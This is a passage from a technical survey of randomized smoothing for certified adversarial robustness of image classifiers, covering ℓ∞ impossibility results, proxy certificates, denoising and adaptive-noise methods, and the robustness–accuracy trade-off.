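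Lecuyer and colleagues started from the same Inception-v3 network in their own experiments, so the baseline matches more closely. They added a small noisy network in front of it and fine-tuned the combination. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3% at their lowest noise setting for ImageNet, and to 57.7% and 37.7% at the next two. The 68.3% model had a certified accuracy of 59% against perturbations smaller than 0.09. One year later, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius more than five times as large, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Part of this improvement may come from the different network and training, but the theorem clearly contributed, because certified accuracy was lower when Cohen and colleagues applied the earlier bounds to their own σ = 0.25 model.

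## The limits of smoothing certificates

A smoothing certificate covers a ball in the ℓ2 norm, but many threat models limit the change to each pixel value instead. With d pixel values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees robustness only within an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, which shrinks as images get larger.

| | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 224-by-224 colour image (d = 150,528) |
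|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by R = 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| R needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Smallest σ that can certify that R with 100,000 noisy copies | 0.46 | 3.2 |

On the larger image, R = 1 covers less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. Certifying 8/255 would require noise with a standard deviation more than three times the whole pixel range. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 1, whose clean accuracy was already only 44%, cannot certify more than 2.5/255.

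### Why a different noise distribution does not help

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, which suits the round ℓ2 ball better than the ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube. But Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that no noise distribution avoids the problem for the ℓ∞ ball if the certificate has to hold for every base classifier.

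Suppose smoothing protects every input whose top label leads by more than a share Δ of the votes. Then no allowed perturbation can shift the noise distribution by more than Δ in total variation, because a larger shift would break the guarantee for some base classifier. If the adversary can move the image by a length L in some direction, then any interval of length L along that direction can hold at most a share Δ of the noise, so the noise must spread over at least 1/Δ such intervals.

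In ℓ∞, the adversary can reach a distance of ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise has to be large in all of them. Adding up the squares gives

$$\mathbb E\|\eta\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon^2d^2}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}$$

For ℓ∞, the average noise variance per pixel value grows in proportion to d, the number of pixel values. In ℓ2, the adversary can move the input only ε in each direction, so the same argument gives a variance per value that does not depend on d.

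The constant of 1/800 makes this theorem weak at current image sizes. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with a lead of half the votes, it requires a typical noise level of at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on a 224-by-224 image, while Gaussian smoothing would need about 2.6 and 18. The theorem shows how the noise must grow with dimension, but its minimum is far below the noise that known methods need.

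Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, get more informative numbers from narrower assumptions. The noise has to be independent and identically distributed across pixel values, and the certificate may use only the vote shares of the top two labels. Their proof considers a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and chooses a label from the total. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent values partly cancel, whereas an adversary who raises every value by ε moves the total by εd. An ε of a few times σ/√d is therefore enough to change the label. With two labels, the largest ℓ∞ radius that any such noise can certify is at most

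$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d\,(1-p_A)}}$$

For σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote on a 224-by-224 image, this limit is 2.3/255. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255, so an alternative could certify at most about three times as much.

Giving the noise the same shape as the ℓ∞ ball makes the certified radius even smaller. Kumar and colleagues show that if the noise is uniform between −b and b in each pixel value, the certified ℓ∞ radius stays below 2b/d, even when every vote agrees. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, this limit is 0.14/255. It is so small because a cube shifted slightly along all d axes at once overlaps very little with its old position.

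Greg Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 using the geometry of norms. They showed that for large images, vote shares under noise cannot support useful ℓ∞ certificates with radii much larger than order 1/√d.

### What more information about the base classifier can add

All three results concern certificates that use only vote shares and must therefore hold for every base classifier with those shares, including the worst. A certificate that uses more information can exclude some of these classifiers.

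In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, where f returned B only in an interval centred on zero, A's 54% of the votes gave a certified radius of just 0.1. Suppose the defender also knows how quickly A's vote share changes around zero. By symmetry, the slope there is zero. This rules out the half-space classifier that limited the radius to 0.1, because its vote share for A falls steadily in one direction. The worst classifier consistent with both facts assigns A to a central interval that holds 54% of the noise. A then keeps its majority for shifts of up to 0.43, so the certified radius is about four times as large.

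Linyi Li and colleagues proposed a different addition in 2022, called double sampling, which also counts votes under a second noise distribution. They proved that if the base classifier labels noisy copies correctly out to a certain distance, the ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss from converting to ℓ∞. So the impossibility results allow large ℓ∞ certificates for a particular network, but only if the defender learns more about it than its vote shares. The defender also estimates this additional information from samples, so α has to cover the chance that those estimates are wrong.

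### Classes that lose ground

Smoothing also moves a curved decision boundary towards the class it encloses, because noisy copies of a point on the boundary land outside the enclosed region more often than inside it. A flat boundary stays in place.

A classifier with two input values and two labels might assign one label to a quarter of the plane, a region with a right-angled corner. At the corner, only 25% of noisy copies get that label. Along the line that bisects the corner, the label gets a majority only beyond a distance of 0.77σ, so its region in the smoothed classifier shrinks as the noise increases.

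The effect can be drastic in high dimensions. Noise with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 has a typical length of 27.7. If a two-class classifier assigned one label only inside a ball of smaller radius, most noisy copies of even the image at the ball's center would land outside it. The smoothed classifier would then never return that label. A ball of radius 27.7 can contain every valid image. Training on noisy images helps by teaching the network to extend each class far beyond the range of valid images, but some classes may benefit more than others.

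In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues argue that this shrinkage lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others, and that training on noise does not necessarily solve the problem. This harm is separate from the failure probability α, since the certificates can all be correct even if the smoothed classifier rarely recognizes one of the classes.

### Rounding errors and random numbers

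The smoothing theorem treats pixel values and noise as real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Suppose a noisy pixel value is near 0.001. If the original value was 0, the noise was also about 0.001, which the computer stores in very fine steps. If the original was 0.5, the noise was about −0.499, which standard double precision stores in steps 256 times as coarse. A base classifier that looked at the last digits of the noisy value could often tell the two cases apart, however much the noise distributions overlap in theory. Ordinary networks are unlikely to do this, but the possibility means that the theorem does not hold for every base classifier on a real computer, as it is supposed to.

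One fix is to store images as integers, draw the noise from a fixed grid with known probabilities, and prove the certificate for that discrete noise. The program should also round every vote bound and radius down.

The certificate also depends on the random number generator. If a faulty or manipulated generator produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 when the program assumes 0.5, every reported radius is 11% too large. Drawing more noisy copies does not correct this, because they all come from the same generator. The defender needs to test the generator's output and prevent an adversary from controlling it. Cryptographic generators are the natural choice for this.

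### Deciding with fewer noisy copies

Certifying an image with 100,000 noisy copies means running the network 100,000 times. Much of this work is unnecessary if the developer only wants to know whether the radius reaches a chosen value. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share above 84.1%. An image with a share of 99% can be certified at this radius with far fewer copies, and only images with shares close to 84.1% need many.

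Voráček's confidence sequences avoid this waste by letting the sampling stop at any time. In one version, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit and bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if the top label's share were exactly 84.1%. If the true share is no higher than that, the gambler's capital has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000 units. The program can therefore certify the image at α = 0.001 as soon as the capital reaches 1,000.

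With well-chosen stakes, this takes about 50 copies on average when the true share is 99%, and about 24,000 when it is 85%. Lin and colleagues found that the betting method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. For networks trained on noise, certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary smoothing at every radius. Unlike most shortcuts, the method does not weaken the guarantee, but the developer learns only whether the image passes at the chosen radius.

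### Replacing the noisy copies with an approximation

Lin and colleagues go further and avoid running the network on noisy copies at all. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing:

1. runs the network once on the clean image and computes how its internal features respond to small changes in the pixels
2. assumes that this response is linear, which gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores under noise
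3. approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of positive numbers that sum to one
4. draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which is cheap, and counts how often the predicted label comes first
5. applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to this count and converts the result into a radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula.

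The method takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, it certifies a CIFAR-10 image with a compact network in 1.4 seconds, compared with 691 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

Those speeds are impressive, but the certificates are doubtful. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not any mismatch between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one approximation, the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution. This bound applies when the scores vary little, contains an unspecified constant, and leaves out the error from assuming a linear response. That error may be large, because noise with a length of 28 is not a small change to a CIFAR-10 image.

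Their own results show that the error can be large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing has a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero, compared with a reported 85.4% for the new method. A certificate at radius zero requires only that a little over half of the noisy copies get the correct label, and 100,000 copies are enough to estimate that share very precisely. If both figures describe the same network, the new method's lower bound on the vote share is false for about three quarters of the test images. On ImageNet the corresponding figures are 0.4% and 67.0%. Until someone bounds the whole approximation error, the method's radii are estimates and should not count towards certified accuracy.

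### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also replaces most of the sampling, but it states what the user gives up. Its proxy certificate accepts an image if the network gives the image's label a high enough score on a single noisy copy. The paper sets this score threshold with conformal risk control, which uses calibration data to limit an average error rate.

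Let t be the tolerated rate of false approvals, usually 5%. A false approval happens when an adversary changes an image's label and the proxy approves the altered image anyway. To calibrate the proxy for a radius r, the developer:

1. collects n unlabelled images from the distribution that the system will face in use, typically 200 to 500, and keeps them out of training
2. finds each image's label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies, then runs the full smoothing certificate at radius r
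3. adds noise once more to each image and records the score that the network gives to its label
4. counts, for each possible threshold, the images that smoothing did not certify but whose score exceeds the threshold
5. adds one to this count, divides by n + 1, and chooses the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than the corrected level below.

$$t_r=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(t)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

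No perturbation of size r changes the label of an image that smoothing certified, so certified images cannot lead to false approvals. Step 4 therefore counts only the uncertified images.

The corrected level is lower than t because an adversary can also try to raise the chance of approval. Approval depends on a noisy copy of the image, so the smoothing theorem limits this increase too. If the clean image is approved with probability β, the altered one is approved with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). This bound is concave in β, so it also holds for averages over images. With t = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the corrected level is 2.7%, and a calibration set of 500 images may contain at most 12 uncertified images above the threshold.

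In use, the system needs 50 noisy copies to choose the label and one more for the proxy. If g is the classifier that chooses the label, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\ \mathbf 1\{g(x+\delta)\ne g(x)\}\cdot\Pr_{\eta}\big[\text{proxy approves } x+\delta\big]\Big]\le t$$

where the average is over the calibration set and the future image, which makes this a marginal guarantee. The adversary may know the network, the clean image and the procedure, but not the noise that the system will draw.

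Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using the settings above:

| | Images certified or approved | Of all images, also correctly classified | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy rejects | 72.35% | not stated | 829 on average |

The certificate itself takes 1,950 times less computation, but the whole prediction takes only 39 times less because choosing the label still requires 50 runs. The proxy also approved some images that smoothing had not certified, amounting to 2.29% of all images. These approvals account for the combined system's entire lead over smoothing (72.35% to 70.06%), so the lead is not a gain in proven robustness. Some of these images may still be robust, since smoothing is conservative.

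The proxy falls further behind smoothing at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it approves 29% of images, while smoothing certifies 55%. At 0.75, the corrected level is about 0.08%, so the proxy would need at least 1,200 calibration images to approve anything.

### What a targeted user loses

Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate for each image, whereas the proxy limits only the average chance across images. With the proxy, a user whose image is vulnerable may get a false certificate every time.

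The risk also varies by class. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.12 and 500 calibration images, Zargarbashi and colleagues found:

| Class | Images approved by the proxy | Approved but not certified by smoothing | Share of approvals that smoothing did not certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.16% | 12.4% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.75% | 12.0% |
| Truck | 62.1% | 3.46% | 5.6% |
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.51% | 3.8% |
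| All ten classes | 47.0% | 2.80% | 5.95% |

The last column matters most to someone who relies on an approval. For deer and cats, about one approval in eight lacks a certificate, compared with one in 26 for ships. Approvals are also riskier when scores are just above the threshold. In one band of such scores, 10 to 11% of images were approved without a certificate, compared with 0.1% of the highest-scoring tenth of images.

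An attacker can exploit this unevenness. The guarantee assumes that clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but an attacker who wants one false approval will look for a deer image with a borderline score. The attacker can also resubmit the altered image until the proxy approves it, because each query draws new noise.

The risk also varies between calibration sets. Over 500 random sets of 500 images, the share of approvals without a certificate averaged 2.80% with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points, so some sets exceeded the corrected level of 2.97%. With 50 calibration images, the standard deviation was 1.92 percentage points.

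Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each class, which would need more calibration data. At radius 0.14, the formula requires at least 36 images for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, or 36,000 in all, and every image needs its own full smoothing certificate. They recommend the proxy for uses that can tolerate some false approvals, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs warrant the compute needed for a full certificate. An average over ordinary inputs offers little protection for a login system or a malware filter, where the attacker chooses the input and needs to succeed only once.

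## Methods that reduce the accuracy cost of smoothing

Smoothing lowers clean accuracy partly because ordinary networks are bad at recognizing noisy images. Better training or preprocessing can improve their recognition, but noise also erases detail that no classifier can recover. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is at most 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Raising this limit with the same number of copies requires more noise, which erases more detail.

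Standard smoothing also applies one σ to every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) found that the σ that gives a CIFAR-10 test image its largest certified radius varies widely between images, so any single σ is too high for some and too low for others.

### Training the base classifier

The simplest method is to train the classifier on noisy images. Lin and colleagues found that, at σ = 0.5, this raised the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 8.4% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 56.5% on ImageNet.

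Noise training teaches the network to label each noisy copy correctly, but the certified radius depends on how many copies of the same image agree. Three later methods train for agreement more directly:

- SmoothAdv (2019) applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. It looks for a perturbation that raises the loss of the average prediction over several noisy copies, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image.
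- MACER (2020) trains the network to enlarge the certified radius itself. It uses average class scores instead of votes, because a vote count has no useful gradient.
- Consistency regularization (2020) penalizes noisy copies whose predictions differ from the average prediction.

With F(x + η) for the class probabilities on one noisy copy and F̄(x) for their average, the consistency penalty is

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\eta)\big)\big]+\lambda_2\,H\big(\bar F(x)\big)$$

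The first term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The second is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when that prediction spreads probability over many labels. Without the second term, the network could minimize the first by giving every copy the same uncertain prediction.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collected the published results. Each cell gives a model's certified accuracy, with its clean accuracy in brackets.

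| Training | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 43.0% (75.0%) | 22.0% (66.0%) | 49.0% (67.0%) |
| SmoothAdv | 57.6% (75.6%) | 38.3% (57.4%) | 56.0% (65.0%) |
| MACER | 59.0% (81.0%) | 38.0% (66.0%) | 57.0% (68.0%) |
| Consistency | 58.1% (75.8%) | 37.8% (52.3%) | 50.0% (55.0%) |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, all three methods gain about 15 points of certified accuracy over noise training without losing clean accuracy. At radius 1.0, they gain about 16 points. MACER again loses no clean accuracy, but SmoothAdv loses 9 points and consistency regularization loses 14. The figures come from separate papers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

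Each cell also gives the result of the best model for that radius, so a row can mix several models. MACER's clean accuracy of 81% and its certified accuracy of 38% at radius 1.0 come from different networks, so a user can't get both from one model.

Certified accuracy can also mislead when it is reported without clean accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always returns the same label is robust at every radius. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, its certified accuracy would be 10% at any radius.

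### Denoising before classifying

Noise training usually requires a new classifier for each σ. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) leaves a pretrained classifier unchanged and puts a custom-trained denoiser in front of it, although each σ still needs its own denoiser. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network, so the certificate needs no new proof. But the method's first results on ImageNet at radius 0.5 were a certified accuracy of 33% and a clean accuracy of 60%, both lower than noise training achieved.

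Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by removing Gaussian noise of many different strengths, so the same model can serve different values of σ. At step t of the noise schedule, the model sees training images of the form

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σε instead. Multiplying this by √a_t gives an image of the right form if a_tσ² = 1 − a_t, so the matching step is the one where

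$$a_t=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues used expect pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual one. A σ of 0.5 on the usual scale is therefore 1.0 on the model's scale, and a_t is one half. For each noisy copy, the program:

1. adds the noise and multiplies the image by √a_t, about 0.71 in this example
2. runs the diffusion model once, at step t, to estimate the clean image
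3. gives this estimate to an ordinary classifier and records its label.

The program then counts the labels and computes the radius as usual. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 copies of CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 graphics processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each. This produces sharper images, but some of the detail is invented and may belong to another class. The single-step estimates are blurrier but more faithful to the original, and the classifiers recognized them better. A multi-step procedure without fresh noise worked better still. At σ = 1, it raised one network's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy.

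Much of diffusion models' advantage over custom denoisers seems to come from training on many noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images denoised by a diffusion model trained only at that noise level, compared with 72.3% of images denoised by one trained on the full range.

### What "free" means

Carlini and colleagues used both models off the shelf and trained nothing, but their method still reduces clean accuracy. Without smoothing, their classifiers were 97.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% accurate on ImageNet.

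| Noise level (σ) | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Loss (points) | ImageNet clean accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.1% | 9.8 | 82.8% | 5.8 |
| 0.50 | 77.0% | 20.9 | 77.1% | 11.5 |
| 1.00 | 49.5% | 48.4 | 60.0% | 28.6 |

At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the new method had a certified accuracy of 71.1%, up from 57% for the best earlier methods.

Some of that gain came from stronger classifiers and more data. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a much larger image collection. Carlini and colleagues also tested a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, whose clean accuracy was 95.2% undefended and 83.8% with smoothing at σ = 0.25. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, slightly below that of the three training methods above.

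Denoising helps less at large radii. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, it reached 13.1% certified accuracy, while the best of the trained methods it was compared with reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise even a single denoising step introduces content from the wrong class.

Briefly fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images recovers some of the lost accuracy. It raised the ViT's clean accuracy from 88.1% to 91.2% at σ = 0.25 and from 77.0% to 81.5% at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy rose by 2.5 points at radius 0.5 and 3.4 points at radius 1.0.

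### Training on the denoiser's mistakes

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced the remaining errors to the denoiser's estimate of the noise. If ε is the true noise and ε̂ the estimate, the denoised image is

$$\hat x = x+\sigma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)$$

Any error in the estimate is therefore multiplied by σ before it reaches the classifier. They address this with a form of adversarial training on the noise. For each training image, they draw random noise, change it by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result.

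Compared with fine-tuning on random noise, this method raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 57.0% to 62.8% at radius 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 75.2% in the comparison at radius 0.5 but rose from 72.8% to 75.2% in the one at radius 1.0. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, a net gain of only six images in a test of 100.

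*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) does nearly the opposite. It leaves out of fine-tuning the images on which the classifier has low confidence, which it treats as a sign that the denoiser has added content that was not in the original. Both choices are reasonable, because hard examples are useful if they still show the original object, but if the denoiser has turned a cat into a convincing dog, training the network to label the image a cat would probably make the network worse.

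### Choosing the noise level for each image

Computing σ from the input image, instead of using a single σ for all images, breaks the proof of the smoothing theorem. The theorem compares the votes at the original and altered images under the same noise. An adversary who changes the image may also change σ, and the votes at the original image then no longer limit the votes at the altered one. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that existing input-dependent methods may be unsound for this reason.

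Even a small change in σ matters in high dimensions. Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 30.5 at σ = 0.55, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 in each case. A worst-case base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels almost perfectly and label them differently. According to Sun and colleagues, earlier attempts to extend the Neyman–Pearson proof allowed σ to vary only slightly. Other methods stored a region with its own σ around each test image, which made later predictions depend on earlier ones.

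Sun and colleagues instead require σ to be constant near the image. Suppose that the system would choose the same σ for every image within distance R_σ of x, and that ordinary smoothing with this σ certifies a radius R_c. Then the prediction cannot change within

$$R=\min(R_\sigma,\,R_c)$$

Inside this ball, the adaptive classifier is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed σ, so the original theorem applies no matter how σ varies outside the ball.

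The method chooses σ with a second smoothed classifier, whose labels are the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. An ordinary smoothing certificate for this classifier gives R_σ, the radius within which the choice of σ stays the same. Splitting the failure probability α equally between the two certificates barely reduces the certified radius. With σ = 1 and 99% of 100,000 noisy copies classified the same way, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

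The proof is sound, but the accuracy gains are less convincing. These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, where the method chooses between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The radius 0 column gives clean accuracy. Multiscale is an earlier adaptive method.

| | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
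| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that dual smoothing beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even though its classifier was not fine-tuned. Dual smoothing's advantage is that a single system also certifies some images at radius 2.0.

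The CIFAR-10 results are similar. With off-the-shelf classifiers, a fixed σ of 0.5 gives the highest certified accuracy at every tested radius from 0.5 to 1.5. Dual smoothing does better only at larger radii, where its certified accuracy is below 5%, compared with 10% for a classifier that always returns the same label.

A perfect choice of σ for each image would do at least as well as any fixed value, so the problem must be the classifier that chooses σ. In these experiments, that classifier receives images with noise of σ = 1, to avoid limiting the final radius. It therefore has to predict how much noise an image can tolerate when heavy noise already hides much of the image.

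Dual smoothing takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1. For ImageNet, finding the best σ for the training images took about 42 hours on 128 GPUs.

### Averaging pixels and randomizing weights

Another approach is to simplify the noisy image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels and replaces each pixel with the average of its group. If the groups are fixed in advance, averaging n pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. For ImageNet, each group has about 50 pixels, which reduces the noise about sevenfold.

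This makes the image easier for the network to recognize, so more of the noisy copies get the same label. It does not make the radius seven times larger, because the ratio of perturbation to noise is unchanged. An adversary who spreads a perturbation evenly over 50 pixels also moves their average by only a seventh of the perturbation's length.

Superpixels depend on the image, and Goli and Farnia's theorem for this case requires the averaging operation to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image. Superpixels cannot meet this condition, because a tiny change in colour can move a whole pixel from one group to another. The certificates can still be valid without this theorem. If the program computes new superpixels for each noisy copy, the grouping is part of the base classifier, and the ordinary smoothing theorem covers it.

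Goli and Farnia report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at the same σ, but their ImageNet test used only ten labels. They also used standard pretrained networks, so training with noise might give some of the same gain.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) works with a pretrained network's internal features instead of pixels. The paper claims better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 "without compromising the clean accuracy", but it compares the method with other certified models, and beating their clean accuracy doesn't show that it matches an undefended network. On ImageNet, the method trails methods that use diffusion models, though it runs 9 to 12 times faster.

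Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add noise to the network's weights as well as to the image and take a majority vote over both. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a randomized classifier's error on new data by its training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the divergence KL between the distribution of the trained weights and a distribution fixed before training. In the version without an adversary, with m training images, the bound is

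$$\text{error}\le\text{training margin error}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. The margin error also counts correct predictions that win by too little. A further theorem extends the guarantee to all perturbations within a certified radius.

The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. With 50,000 training images and δ = 1%, the penalty is 7.4 percentage points even if the KL divergence is zero. The penalty exceeds 100 percentage points once the KL divergence passes about 3,100, and networks with millions of weights usually have a far larger one.

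In theory, both the error bound and the certified radius depend on the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. This suggests keeping the norm small during training. Jin and colleagues do this by penalizing similarity between a layer's weight vectors, and report better certified robustness with little extra training time.

### The loss that remains

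This table compares the strongest 2025 results with the 2022 results of Carlini and colleagues. Clean accuracy is again in brackets. The undefended figures are for the classifiers Carlini and colleagues used.

| Dataset and method | Undefended accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 65.5% (91.2%) | 35.5% (81.5%) |
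| CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 97.9% | 62.8% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) |
| ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues | 88.6% | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 88.6% | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |
| ImageNet, Sun and colleagues | 88.6% | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) |

Lin and colleagues list much higher figures for CIFAR-10 in 2026. At radius 1.0, they report 75.2% for their own method and 74.0% for UCAN, the method of *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. The table omits the 75.2% result because it relies on an approximation with no bound on its total error. UCAN adds more noise to some pixels than to others, so it certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Its result is comparable only if the stated radius is the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis.

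On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the fine-tuned 2022 model is still ahead on both clean and certified accuracy. It loses 6.7 points of clean accuracy, and another 25.7% of images are classified correctly but have no certificate at that radius. At radius 1.0, each model leads on one measure. The 2022 model loses 16.4 points of clean accuracy and certifies 35.5% of images, while Hedayatnia and colleagues' model certifies 46.6% but has clean accuracy 22.7 points below the undefended ViT. Part of that difference is due to their smaller network.

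On ImageNet, the 2022 method loses 5.8 points of clean accuracy at radius 0.5 and 11.5 at radius 1.0. At both radii, Hedayatnia and colleagues' model has higher certified accuracy and a clean accuracy 9.6 points below the undefended reference, but it was tested on 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of more than four points. The 5.8-point loss, the smallest in the table, was measured on 1,000 images and is almost five standard errors from zero.

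## Whether robustness must cost accuracy in principle

Every smoothed classifier in the previous section lost clean accuracy, but that does not prove that every robust classifier must. The loss could come from the data distribution, in which case no robust classifier can avoid it. It could also come from a shortage of training data, or from the way people build and train networks.

### A distribution that forces a trade-off

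The best-known argument that some loss is unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a distribution with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features per input:

- x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
- each of the other d features is normal, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054. A single weak feature barely predicts the label. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. If p = 0.95, the strong feature x₁ matches the label only 95% of the time.

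Suppose an adversary can change each feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.108. It can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves the mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The adversary can't flip x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1. Random noise of the same size would barely move the average of the weak features, so a classifier can tolerate it with almost no loss of accuracy in this example.

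The theorem follows from comparing clean and attacked inputs. Let u be the probability that a classifier returns the indicated label when x₁ and the weak features indicate the same one. Let v be the probability that it sides with the weak features when they conflict with x₁. On clean data the two agree with probability p, so

$$\text{clean accuracy}=pu+(1-p)v$$

After the attack, the weak features indicate the wrong label. If x₁ is right, the classifier has to side with x₁ against them. If x₁ is also wrong, it has to reject the label that both indicate. Therefore

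$$\text{robust accuracy}\le p(1-v)+(1-p)(1-u)$$

If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then p(1−u) + (1−p)(1−v) ≤ δ. Multiplying both sides by p/(1−p) gives

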